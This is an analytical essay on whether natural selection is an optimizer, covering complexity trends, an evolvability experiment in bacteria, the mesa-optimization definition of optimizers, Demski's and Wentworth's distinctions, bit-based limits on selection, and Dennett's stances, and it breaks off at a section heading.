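The most complex organisms alive today are much more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. The biologist Daniel McShea pointed out that this increase could happen in two ways. In a driven trend, lineages are more likely to gain complexity than to lose it. In a passive trend, gains and losses are equally likely, but an organism can only be so simple and still live. If life began near that minimum complexity, it could only spread towards greater complexity.

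Suppose, for example, that every lineage starts at a complexity of 1, the minimum. In each period, half the lineages at each level go up by 1 and the other half go down by 1, or stay put if they are already at the minimum. After four periods, the average has risen to about 2.2, and one lineage in sixteen has reached 5. Yet the most common level is still 1, and only lineages at the minimum had any tendency to become more complex.

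McShea proposed tests to tell the two kinds of trend apart. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* describes one that compares ancestors with their descendants. In a driven trend, increases should outnumber decreases. But counting every lineage in the model would be misleading. In the fourth period, half of the lineages go up and only five-sixteenths go down, because those at the minimum cannot go lower. McShea therefore recommended counting only cases in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average.

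Another test is to examine the spread of complexity within a smaller group whose members are far from the lower limit. In a passive trend, the whole distribution has a long tail of complex lineages, but the spread within such a group should be roughly symmetrical because the limit doesn't affect it. If the smaller group also has a long upper tail, the trend is probably driven.

In a 1991 review, McShea found almost no evidence that complexity generally increases. *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* reports that most biologists still believe it does. The evidence is better for particular groups. The cyanobacteria study concludes that the complexity of the bacteria's genome sequences has followed a driven trend. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals*, which uses both kinds of test, finds that changes in the complexity of mammals' backbones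 were "both directional and sustained".

A driven trend need not have a goal or even result from selection within populations, since biased mutation could also produce one. Conversely, selection may be strong throughout a passive trend if it favours complexity in some lineages and simplicity in others, as when parasites lose organs they no longer use. Average complexity can also rise because complex species split more often or die out less often. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that McShea's "driven" category leaves out such trends, although other researchers count them as active rather than passive.

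### An experiment on the evolution of evolvability

Past selection might still make useful mutations more likely if the same challenges keep coming back. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation evolvability. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (2025), Barnett, Meister and Rainey tested whether selection could improve this capacity in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*.

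The bacterium has two forms that can arise from each other by mutation. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid. The other makes no cellulose and does well once a mat exists. The team required each lineage to alternate between the two. They grew one form for several days, looked for mutants of the other, and used a single colony of mutants to start the next round. Because each round began with only one form, mutation had to produce the other each time. If no mutants of the other form appeared, the lineage went extinct and the team replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage.

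The experiment had four groups of eight lineages. One group died out. In two others, bacteria that had lost a DNA repair gene took over, and this loss raised mutation rates across the genome at least 300-fold. In the fourth group, which switched between forms 80 times, the mutation rate rose in only one place in the genome.

The mutations occurred in a gene that stops the cell from making cellulose. Near the gene's start is a sequence of seven DNA letters. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the sequence shifts how everything after it is read and disables the gene. Losing the copy restores the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Repeated sequences also cause copying errors, so each additional copy tends to make further switches more likely. The rate of such mutations eventually rose about 10,000-fold.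 As they became common, the extinction rate fell from 26% to 10% per switch.

Several of the earlier mutations had increased the gene's activity, which also made copying errors more likely. But every earlier mutation spread because it produced the form that did well at the time, so its later benefits are not needed to explain its spread.

A follow-up experiment shows most clearly why the result looks like foresight. The team started 32 lineages with one extra copy of the sequence, reduced the population size by a factor of 30 and allowed only 24 hours per switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy. All of these failed to switch back the next day and went extinct. The lineages that lasted had gained copies instead, and averaged eight extra copies after ten switches.

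*Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics*, a press release about the work from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, presents the results as a challenge to the view that evolution has no foresight. Barnett and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They call natural selection a blind process and write only that mutation "appears to anticipate" environmental changes. A statement in Scimex's *How evolution can improve the ability to evolve* (2025) likewise says that apparent foresight can emerge "without violating the principles of evolution".

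The cautious reading is right. In the follow-up, most lineages made the first switch in a way that left them unable to make the second, and selection removed them only after they had failed. The survivors were well prepared because the second switch required the same ability as earlier ones. If the team had stopped alternating the two forms, the unstable gene would have kept producing the wrong one.

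People also predict the future from the past, but a person who learns that a pattern is about to end can change her plans before it does. The bacteria could lose their unstable gene only after the pattern ended, when lineages that kept switching did worse than those that had stopped.

It is also unclear how often selection among lineages can achieve this outside a laboratory. The localised mechanism evolved in only one of the four groups, and all four would have died out early if the team had not replaced extinct lineages. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up was contrived and that such strict selection on lineages is probably rare in nature. They expect it mainly in pathogens, which must repeatedly evade a host's immune system and often pass between hosts in small numbers. Many pathogenic bacteria have similar unstable repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their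 hosts.

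## Natural selection as a search with an objective

The *Pseudomonas* bacteria acquired their unstable gene by trial and error. Trial and error is a kind of search, so one could define an optimizer by how it finds good options instead of by the states it ends up in.

The best-known definition of this kind comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for outputs, plans, strategies or similar elements that do well by an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A route planner qualifies, for example, because its code calculates the travel times of possible routes and compares them. Learning algorithms also qualify, because they search through possible settings of a model's parameters.

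Flint doesn't count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it cannot bring back water that has escaped, while Hubinger and colleagues exclude it because it runs no search. The optimizer was the person who considered various ways to close a bottle and chose one. On their view, whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically carries out, not only on its results.

Hubinger explained this choice in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. The model may learn to head for the exit or for the arrow, and nobody can tell which until someone moves the arrow. To predict which kind of model the training will produce, researchers have to consider what each kind looks like inside. The definition was therefore meant for trained models, and it less clearly suits the processes that produce them.

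Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless count evolution as an optimizer. They write that, to a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive fitness, and they call it a base optimizer that produced human brains. Their glossary defines a base optimizer as an optimizer that searches through algorithms, so evolution ought to satisfy every clause of the definition. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" that they don't expect to survive intense scrutiny. But they add that it is also, to some extent, an existence proof, which requires evolution to be an optimizer.

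### The system, the space and the search

In *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes referred to as "optimisers"*, Fowler argues that evolution fails the definition. The argument Fowler considers weakest is about the word "system". A person who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap, but evolution is just a change in gene frequencies, and nothing separate makes the change. Anyone who replies that the system optimizes itself has to say what the system is, and the candidates are things like "the environment" or all the matter on the Earth's surface.

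Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that some optimization processes have something in charge of them and others don't, and that he couldn't see why this mattered. He is right that the definition doesn't require two separate parts, but the choice of system affects what "internally" means. If the system is a population of wolves, much of the testing happens outside it, because deer and hard winters determine which wolves starve. If the system also includes the deer and the weather, the testing is internal, but only because the system now contains everything relevant. The second choice is more natural, and Flint treats a house and its builders the same way.

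The search space could be the set of possible DNA sequences. A gene 1,000 letters long has 4^1,000 possible sequences, or about 10^602. John Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, points out that evolution does not search this space but only samples a relatively small part of it. This can't disqualify evolution as a search, since a chess program also examines a tiny fraction of the possible games. It matters more that nobody has set the limits of evolution's space. If a mutation duplicates part of a gene, the longer gene can mutate into sequences that were not among the 10^602.

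*Searching for Fundamentals and Commonalities of Search* (2012), a chapter in a book about search in animals and algorithms, gives a strict criterion for search. An animal begins to search when it starts to seek a goal, and the goal is whatever natural selection has adapted the behaviour to achieve. Learning about its surroundings by chance does not count. A wolf following a scent meets this criterion. If the criterion were extended to natural selection itself, selection would fail it, because no earlier round of selection adapted it for anything. But the criterion was designed for animals, and taken literally it would also exclude a route-planning program.

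*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best one. Natural selection fits the first half of this definition. Wolves with longer and shorter legs live in the same forest, and the forest affects how many cubs each kind leaves. But selection has no final step that returns a result, and drift can eliminate the best variant. It is reasonable to call selection a search as long as one doesn't assume it keeps its best result.

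### Does the objective have to be represented?

Fowler's stronger objection is that fitness is not represented anywhere. An engineer who trains a model can point to the code that calculates the error. No part of a forest contains a formula for fitness, or even a record of how fit each wolf is. (Fowler's other main argument, that selection can go in circles, is the lazy-river argument.)

Byrnes doubted that the definition should have required representation at all. He imagined two ways of training the same language model. In one, the code calculates the objective explicitly, while in the other, clever hardware makes exactly the same changes to the parameters without ever calculating it. The same process unfolds for the same reason, so it would be odd to call only the first one optimization. Fowler guessed that the second version would be wildly inefficient, much like replacing a search algorithm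 with a gigantic table of answers. Byrnes then gave an example that takes one line of code:

new y = y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

If a computer repeats this line from a suitable starting guess, y approaches 1/√x. When x is 4, the answer is 0.5. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 0.3 × (1.5 − 4 × 0.09 / 2) = 0.396. The next steps give 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998.

Byrnes describes the objective as making the gap between x and 1/y² as small as possible. In this run the gap falls from 7.1 to 2.4, then to 0.53 and 0.04, but the program never calculates it. The computer doesn't need the objective to run the line above, though someone needed it to derive the line from Newton's method. This standard method solves an equation f(y) = 0 by repeatedly replacing y with y − f(y) / f′(y), where f′(y) is the slope of f. If f(y) is 1/y² − x, the slope is −2/y³, and the formula simplifies to that line.

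This is a convincing counterexample. If a program counts as an optimizer when it calculates and prints the gap at every step, it should still count after the calculation and the print statement are deleted. Fowler agreed that this part of the definition probably needs revising, and said the post was mainly meant to show that the definition is flawed, not to discredit every argument that mentions evolution.

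### Reading the objective off the mechanism

Without the representation clause, one could say that any object optimizes for being exactly as it is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which perfectly meets the standard of behaving like a bottle cap. Byrnes suspected that they had added the clause to exclude such cases, and suggested a weaker condition that would also exclude them. Under this condition, it should be fairly easy to deduce the objective by inspecting how the process works, without simulating the whole process first.

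The inverse-square-root program passes this test, but more than one objective fits it. The same line of code is also gradient descent, with a step size of 1, on the quantity xy⁴/8 − y²/4. For positive y, this quantity is lowest at 1/√x, which is also where the gap between x and 1/y² is zero. But whether a step counts as progress can depend on which objective we attribute to the code. If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.8, the next value is 0.176, which increases the gap from 2.4 to 28 but lowers the other quantity.

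Byrnes did not work out what his condition implies for different kinds of selection, but population genetics lets us do so. Selection with constant fitnesses easily meets the condition, because a biologist who knows the fitnesses can deduce that mean fitness will rise and which variant will win. She may have to measure the fitnesses first, perhaps by letting two strains of bacteria compete for a day, but this tests the options without simulating the whole process. An engineer also has to test a wing to measure its drag.

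In the Prisoner's Dilemma, she can deduce from the payoffs that defectors leave more offspring than cooperators in every mixture of the two. The share of defectors is therefore a score that selection always raises, and she can find it without running a simulation. This satisfies the condition too, though few people would have guessed that objective just from believing that selection improves things. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, no score for the whole population keeps rising, so she can deduce only a rule for comparing rivals.

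Byrnes's condition is a clear improvement on explicit representation because it distinguishes between kinds of selection that behave differently, but it is too weak to define an optimizer by itself. Anyone who understands gravity can see that a ball rolling into a valley is moving towards lower ground, so height counts as an objective under the condition, even though "being exactly this ball" does not. The ball does not try out alternatives, though, so the definition still needs the search clause.

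### Wing designs, dairy cows and wolves

Engineers use a version of natural selection, the genetic algorithm, that meets the original definition. A computer stores a population of candidate designs, such as wing shapes written as strings of numbers. It scores each design with a function the programmer wrote, makes more copies of the high scorers, changes some of the copies at random and repeats. The scoring function is the objective, and it is only a few lines of code. If the programmer replaces it, the same algorithm will produce different wings.

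The objective of a breeding programme is outside the animals, but it may still be written down. Suppose a dairy farmer scores her cows as 0.7 × milk + 0.3 × fertility, with each trait rated out of 10. A cow with 9 for milk and 4 for fertility scores 7.5, while one with 6 for milk and 8 for fertility scores 6.6. If the farmer swaps the weights, the second cow wins by 7.4 to 5.5. The herd does not contain the formula, so the programme meets the definition only if the system includes the farmer.

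*Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) describes dog breeding as a mixture of selection and prediction, because a breeder has some idea of what she will get. A reader of the essay added that a programmer who uses a genetic algorithm is a predictive process that sets up a selective one.

Fowler noticed that training AI models on human feedback raises a similar problem, because the standard is in the minds of the people who rate the model's answers. Developers often deal with this by training a second model to imitate the ratings. The second model's scores then serve as the objective, so the training system contains a representation of the raters' standard.

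No formula, inside or outside the pack, determines which wild wolves reproduce. In the genetic algorithm, the computer calculates a score, and the score determines how many copies it makes. In the wild, long legs help a wolf catch deer, and the meat keeps her cubs alive. A biologist may later summarise all this in a number called fitness, but that number only describes the reproduction and doesn't cause it. The farmer's cows are also partly subject to this kind of selection, because a cow with an excellent score leaves no calves if she dies young.

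Evolution on a computer can also happen without an objective. A programmer could delete the scoring function and let small programs copy themselves whenever they found free memory. Programs that copied themselves faster would become more common, but the computer would no longer contain an objective for them, just as a forest contains none for wolves.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) objected to the same definition for a different reason. He thinks people use "optimizer" for two kinds of thing and that Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only one of them.

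A selection process, in his sense, tries options and finds out how good each one is. His main example is simulated annealing, a computer search that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. A selection process can produce any option in the search space and get direct feedback on it. Trying one option doesn't affect how good the others are, and only the final choice matters.

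A control process has only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which uses its sensors to correct its course as it flies. It can't fly several routes and keep the best, and each turn affects which turns are possible afterwards. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts the missile with an imaginary device that can teleport you to any point in space and back. You could use it to find the target by visiting one place after another, and a bad guess would do very little harm.

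The two kinds often occur together. A chess program is a controller during a real game, because it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski also describes a range of controllers that do no searching, such as a thermostat. He regards a plant as something like a very complex thermostat, which achieves complicated things with no apparent representation of a target inside it. He thinks powerful controllers like these deserve attention from safety researchers even though they fail the search-based definition.

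Demski calls natural selection "obviously a selection process". His simplest example of selection is a filter that accepts some things and rejects others. A filter used once can't achieve much, but evolution applies one in every generation, to the descendants of whatever passed the previous one.

Yet Demski had trouble accounting for evolution when he tried to say exactly what separates selection from control. The best criterion he found was that selection is offline and control is online. An offline algorithm can perform terribly for millions of steps as long as its final answer is good. An online algorithm, such as one that keeps learning while it serves customers on a website, has to perform acceptably all the time. Demski was not satisfied with this criterion, because evolution looks much more like an online process.

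One of his readers thought this was a reason to doubt that evolution is selection at all. The reader argued that evolution gets poor feedback, that each step depends heavily on earlier ones, that it can't go back, and that it never produces a final output separate from the process itself. But the reader granted that evolution tests many variants in parallel, and in this sense accepts some and rejects others.

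The examples from biology support the reader's objection. Not every option is available to evolution at a given time. The citrate-eating bacteria, for example, apparently needed at least one earlier mutation before the final step was possible. A single trial is also unreliable, because chance usually eliminates even a useful new mutation. When fitness depends on frequency, trying one option changes how good the others are. Finally, simulated annealing can visit a terrible solution and move on, but a population that leaves no offspring goes extinct.

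Natural selection still tests variants in parallel, which is probably enough to justify Demski's label. Thousands of variants exist at once and have different outcomes, whereas a missile makes a single flight. How closely a process resembles his ideal of selection also depends on what people add to it. A genetic algorithm can save a copy of the best wing it has found and return to it later. Lenski's team can do something similar by freezing bacteria and reviving them, but wild populations have no equivalent.

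Demski ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis instead of two kinds of object. This fits the virus that became drug-resistant in the macaque, since both analyses of it are valid. A geneticist who wants to know why one mutation replaced the original type will compare the variants that were present, which treats the process as selection. A vet trying to save the monkey has a single virus population to deal with and needs to know how it will respond to the next drug. Every generation matters to her, so she has more reason to think of the population as a controller.

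### Search in the territory and search in a map

Wentworth proposed replacing Demski's distinction with one based on where the options are. A navigation app searches a map before anyone drives the route. A thermostat works directly on the room, which Wentworth calls searching the territory. He argues that this is usually the better distinction because options that a process never tries exist only in somebody's model.

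His example is a person searching a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. She can search the territory with a balance, comparing each rock with the reference weight and then with the best rock so far. Or she can weigh every rock on a scale, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. Both searches can use the same algorithm.

One can make a map before knowing the task and then use it many times. A reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that even someone with only a balance could benefit from sorting the rocks by weight first. Sorting 1,000 rocks takes about 10,000 comparisons, but after that she can place any new reference weight in about 10 comparisons, instead of at least 1,000. But a map can be wrong. The scale may be faulty, or she may mix up the rocks after weighing them.

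Natural selection searches the territory, because it tests each variant in the life of a real organism. It can't go wrong by relying on a bad model of the environment, as a genetic algorithm can if its simulation of airflow is inaccurate. But it also can't use old measurements to answer a new question. If malaria disappeared from a region, a geneticist with a table of fitnesses could immediately predict that the sickle-cell gene would decline, while selection would make the gene rarer only as carriers left fewer children than others.

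Several readers thought Wentworth's distinction was one of degree, since a spreadsheet is also a physical thing. One gave the example of a missile that follows GPS until it is near its target and then switches to its own sensors. Another complained that Wentworth had not defined "search". These criticisms are fair, but natural selection is close to one end of the scale, because it has no map on which to test a mutation before an organism has it. Some of its products do carry maps, such as wolves that remember where they found deer.

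A search in the territory can still have an objective. In the rock example, the reference weight is a physical object that represents the target, but a person who wanted the heaviest rock could find it without a reference weight by always keeping the heavier of two rocks. Selection resembles this second search, since wolves compete with other wolves and nothing compares them with an ideal wolf. Pairwise comparisons can find the heaviest rock because weight is transitive, so if rock A is heavier than B and B is heavier than C, A is heavier than C. Competition between organisms isn't always transitive. When variants beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, no number of comparisons will find a best one.

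## How much selection achieves, measured in bits

However natural selection searches, its results would be very unlikely to arise without it. Yudkowsky turned this idea into a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank all the possible outcomes from worst to best, and find the share that rank at least as high as the one that actually occurred. Then

optimization power = −log₂(share)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the optimization power is 2 bits. Each further bit halves that fraction, so a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 19.9 bits.

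Natural selection is one of Yudkowsky's standard examples of an optimization process, because organisms are extremely improbable arrangements of matter that are good at reproducing. His measure doesn't require anything inside the process to represent an objective, but whoever applies it must supply a ranking of the outcomes and a baseline for how likely each outcome would be without optimization. The score depends heavily on the ranking. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the takeover by defectors scores 0 bits if we rank populations by mean fitness, since every possible population has at least as high a mean fitness.

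### One outcome, four baselines

The baseline matters just as much. Suppose that a variant, A, appears as a single copy among 1,024 asexual organisms and eventually takes over.

| Baseline | Chance that A takes over | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A either takes over or dies out, and both are equally likely | 1/2 | 1 |
| Drift alone decides | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| A has a known 10% advantage | about 18% | 2.5 |
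| The winner is a random sequence of 1,000 DNA letters, and only A's works | 1/4^1,000 | 2,000 |

The drift figure is 1/1,024 because, without differences in fitness, every organism has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population. Drift is the most useful baseline for measuring what selection contributed because it removes only the differences in fitness. Under the random-sequence baseline, the entire gene counts as selection's contribution, even though A may differ from its predecessor by one letter.

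Yudkowsky acknowledges that people's baselines depend on what they find easy. A solution that is obvious to a human seems to take hardly any optimization, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

### Kimura's bits and Haldane's deaths

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had measured selection in a similar way decades earlier. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would occur by chance. By this definition, a variant that goes from a share of 1/1,024 to 100% gains log₂(1,024), or 10 bits, while one that starts at 50% gains 1 bit.

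Kimura connected this gain to the cost of selection, which the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had described in 1957. For A to replace the older variant, a, carriers of a must die or fail to reproduce more often than carriers of A do. Let p be A's share and s its advantage, and suppose that s is small. In each generation, selection removes about s × (1 − p) of the population, and A's share rises by about s × p × (1 − p). The cost per unit of change is therefore 1/p, whatever the value of s. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

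total cost = ln(1/p₀)

If p₀ is 1/1,024, the extra deaths add up to 6.9 times the size of the population, spread over many generations. With a larger advantage, the same number of deaths occurs sooner. The gain in bits is log₂(1/p₀), which is this multiple divided by ln 2, so each bit requires deaths equal to about 69% of the population. The calculation treats one gene at a time and leaves out chance.

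A species that loses too many of its young will die out, which suggests a limit on how fast it can gain information. Kimura estimated a typical substitution load, a measure of this loss, of 0.199 per generation, equivalent to about 0.29 bits. At one generation a year, this would come to about 140 million bits in 500 million years. Kimura himself estimated a total on the order of 100 million bits since the start of the Cambrian.

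### A limit of one bit per generation

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion in *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007). If two parents have 16 children on average and the population stays the same size, two of the 16 survive to reproduce. He counts this selection of one child in eight as 3 bits. He put the figure for mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the species. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* traces this part of the argument to a 1995 paper by Robert Worden, whose limit for a species with N offspring per pair is log₂(N/2) bits per generation.

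Yudkowsky then asked how much information natural selection could protect from copying errors. A harmful mutation persists until a carrier dies or fails to reproduce because of it. A mild one spreads to more organisms first, but removing each mutation still takes one death on average. The more DNA an organism needs, the more such deaths there are. With an error rate of about one in 100 million letters per generation and 1 bit of selection, he calculated that a mammal could maintain about 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes at 2 bits per letter.

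Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the argument, and it gave different results. Another programmer, Wei Dai, rewrote it and reported that the amount of information a population could maintain was proportional to the inverse square of the mutation rate, so halving the rate would quadruple the amount. If that held generally, all three billion letters of the human genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought a gain of around one bit per generation fitted the history of life.

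The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments. He described a program that grows by adding random code, while a programmer may correct only K bits of it. Far more than K bits of the finished program could be useful. Yudkowsky agreed that something similar happens in evolution, such as when a duplicated gene changes slightly and produces a second useful protein. But he replied that selection must still protect every useful letter from copying errors, including letters that took little selection to acquire.

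### Why sex might raise the limit

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual populations could gain information much faster. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022), Worden describes MacKay's model to criticise it. In the model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and only the fitter half survives to breed. It gains up to about 1 bit per generation with mutation alone, but can gain on the order of √G bits with recombination, which mixes the parents' genes.

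Suppose G is 10,000 and all positions start at random. The average organism has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50. The better half of a normal distribution averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the survivors average about 5,040. Their children have the same average, but recombination restores most of the spread, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. In an asexual population, the best lineage would soon take over, and further gains would depend on new mutations.

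If the positions are inherited independently and chance never eliminates a good version, the sexual population reaches a nearly perfect genome in roughly 250 generations. Only one random genome in 2^10,000 is perfect, so the average gain is about 40 bits per generation. But on Yudkowsky's measure, the gain varies between generations. The first generation adds only 2.2 bits, because about a fifth of random genomes are at least as good as the new average.

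MacKay's population exceeds the one-bit limit because a single death can remove bad versions at thousands of positions at once, whereas Haldane's calculation counts separate deaths for each gene.

Worden considers it "absurd" to assume that fitness is a sum of separate contributions. In a chain of chemical reactions, for example, every enzyme has to work, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. He also objects that MacKay counts good positions in the genome, while Worden's limit concerns observable traits. On Worden's measure, a population gains 1 bit when it goes from an even mix of blue and brown eyes to all blue.

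Worden is right that many parts of an organism depend on each other, but multiplying fitness effects doesn't by itself refute MacKay. If each good position multiplied fitness by the same factor, the organisms with the most good positions would still be the fittest, and the same half would survive. The problem for MacKay arises when a change helps only in combination with others.

Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. It could hardly appear all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2%. One organism in 16 has the first stage by chance, and after about 130 generations half the population has it. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can think of no way for sex to speed up this spread. But the stages take this long because they spread one after another. If all ten were useful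 independently, they could spread together through a sexual population in about 130 generations, at 0.3 bits per generation. We can't learn from either man's model how often useful changes are independent in nature.

### Gaining information and keeping it

Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik derived a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measure information by D, the distance from neutral evolution that appears in the fitness flux theorem. It is a sum over all possible outcomes:

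D = sum of (probability with selection) × log₂(probability with selection / probability without selection)

If selection makes it certain that a single copy of A will take over a population of 1,024, D is 10 bits, the same as on Kimura's definition. But a single copy with a 10% advantage has only about an 18% chance of taking over, which makes D about 1.1 bits. D is lower than Kimura's 10 bits because it also takes account of the many variants that fail to take over, while his figure describes only a takeover that succeeded.

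They prove that

gain in D per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 for sexual ones when selection acts on both parents. C is a measure of how much fitness varies in the population. When the differences are small, it is about the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2. In a population of 1,000 asexual organisms, half of which have a 10% advantage, C is about 0.0016 and the limit is 1.6 bits. The proof covers several standard models of reproduction with chance, and does not require fitnesses to be additive or constant.

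This limit can be far higher than the earlier ones because it depends on N and they did not. A single copy of A is guaranteed to take over only if its carrier alone reproduces. In a population of 1,024, C would then be 10, which gives just 1 bit per unit of C. Weak selection only improves A's odds, but it can give up to N bits per unit of C. With stronger selection, more of C goes toward making A spread quickly, which does not affect D once A has either taken over or disappeared. Hledík and colleagues say that Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they left chance out of their calculations.

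With an effective population of 10,000 and a C of 0.03, sexual organisms could gain up to 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

They have no equally general limit for maintaining information, but they calculate it for a gene with two versions. If μ is the mutation rate, strong selection maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of C, while weak selection maintains up to

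N / [μ × (1 + 4Nμ)]

With 100 organisms and a mutation rate of one in 10,000, these come to about 6,900 and 960,000 bits. To test whether the information could be spread across many genes, the team simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 positions, free recombination and a 1% advantage for each good version. The population maintained 88 bits in total, the amount expected if each position had the good version about 67% of the time, so hardly any position had it reliably. Without recombination, populations maintained less information for the same C.

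When Nμ is large, the formula for weak selection approaches 1/(4μ²). Dai reported the same inverse-square relationship from his simulation in 2007. Yudkowsky's argument is closer to the case of strong selection, where the amount is proportional to 1/μ.

### Bits without goals

A large number of bits against a drift baseline is good evidence that selection did something chance would not have done, but it is not evidence of a goal. If a ball could start at any of 1,024 equally likely places in a valley and always rolls to the lowest, it scores 10 bits for lowness, the same as Kimura's variant. *Order-theoretic optimization* accepts that the ball is optimizing, but stresses that this does not involve preferences.

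The number of bits also doesn't depend on who or what did the selecting. A breeder who removes the slowest dogs from a population and a hard winter that kills the same dogs contribute the same number of bits, although only the breeder wanted faster dogs. As one of Yudkowsky's readers complained, the measure also doesn't account for how many trials a process needed, so a variant's takeover scores the same whether it takes a hundred generations or ten thousand.

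We can also produce a high score by choosing the ranking after seeing the outcome. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits if we declare that sequence the best. Yudkowsky therefore adds that attributing a preference to something should shorten our description of what it does by more than it takes to state the preference. He does not consider this enough, because a coin that always lands heads scores 30 bits after 30 flips, but "it always lands heads" describes it just as well as "it wants to land heads".

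In his view, talk of optimization is worth using when we can predict a narrow outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Selection sometimes fits this description. A vet who gives an infected monkey an antiretroviral drug may expect the virus to become resistant without knowing which mutation will make it so. But in the simple case of two variants with known fitnesses, we can predict every step from the equation for p′, and attributing a preference to selection adds nothing to the prediction.

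## Natural selection as Dennett's "Mother Nature"

A geneticist who knows the fitnesses of two variants gains nothing by attributing a preference to selection. But biologists who study wild animals rarely know the fitnesses, and they often explain a trait by asking what it is good for, as if somebody had chosen it. Daniel Dennett defended this habit. He thought biologists who find purposes in evolution are doing the same thing as people who explain each other's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

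### Three stances

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the first, the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's physical makeup. This works for anything in principle, but the calculations are often impractical.

Someone who takes the design stance toward an object assumes that it will do what it is for. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, gives the example of a smoke alarm. A person can predict that it will sound when smoke reaches it without knowing what is inside it. The stance also supports inferences about missing parts. Von Bülow (2014) points out in *Natural Selection and Dennett’s Stances* that an archaeologist who finds a hammer head can work out the shape of one end of the handle from the hole.

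Someone who takes the intentional stance toward something treats it as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. For example, a chess player can expect a computer opponent to take her undefended queen even if she has never seen its code.

Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, so what matters is how much it helps. Von Bülow notes that describing an oxygen atom as eager to bond with hydrogen adds hardly anything to what we learn from the physical stance. Dennett counted something as a true believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", and he held that there is no further fact about whether it really has beliefs. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, explains that Dennett saw only a difference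 of complexity between the preferences of a thermostat and those of an adult human.

### From vending machines to people

Dennett's argument for extending this to evolution begins with a vending machine built to accept American quarters. If it accepts a worthless metal disc, that is a mistake. Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal, and a drinks company chooses it because it accepts those coins. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as a mistake depends on what somebody selected the machine to do.

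Many philosophers accept this for machines but think that human thoughts have a meaning of their own. Dennett asks them to imagine a woman who wants to hibernate until the year 2401. She builds a robot to protect the capsule she sleeps in, and it has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. If the robot's goals are only borrowed from its builder, Dennett argues, then ours are borrowed too, because natural selection built us as vehicles for our genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, he complained that philosophers had dismissed this argument as too radical, even though the biology behind it was uncontested.

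Dennett concluded that the meaning of a thought depends on what selection shaped the brain to do. We find this out the way we find out what an eye is for, by assuming that it is well made and asking what would make sense of it. If two answers make equally good sense, no deeper fact decides between them. Dennett (1993) wrote in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* that "there is just one sort of explanation here" for both minds and evolution.

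An obvious objection is that selection, unlike people, cannot look ahead. Dennett replied that selection differs from an engineer only in degree. Some engineers are unimaginative and will adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, just as selection can favour a variant only if mutation happens to produce it. This understates the difference, because even an unimaginative engineer can reject a bad design on paper, while selection can eliminate it only after some organism has lived with it.

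### Reasons that nobody had

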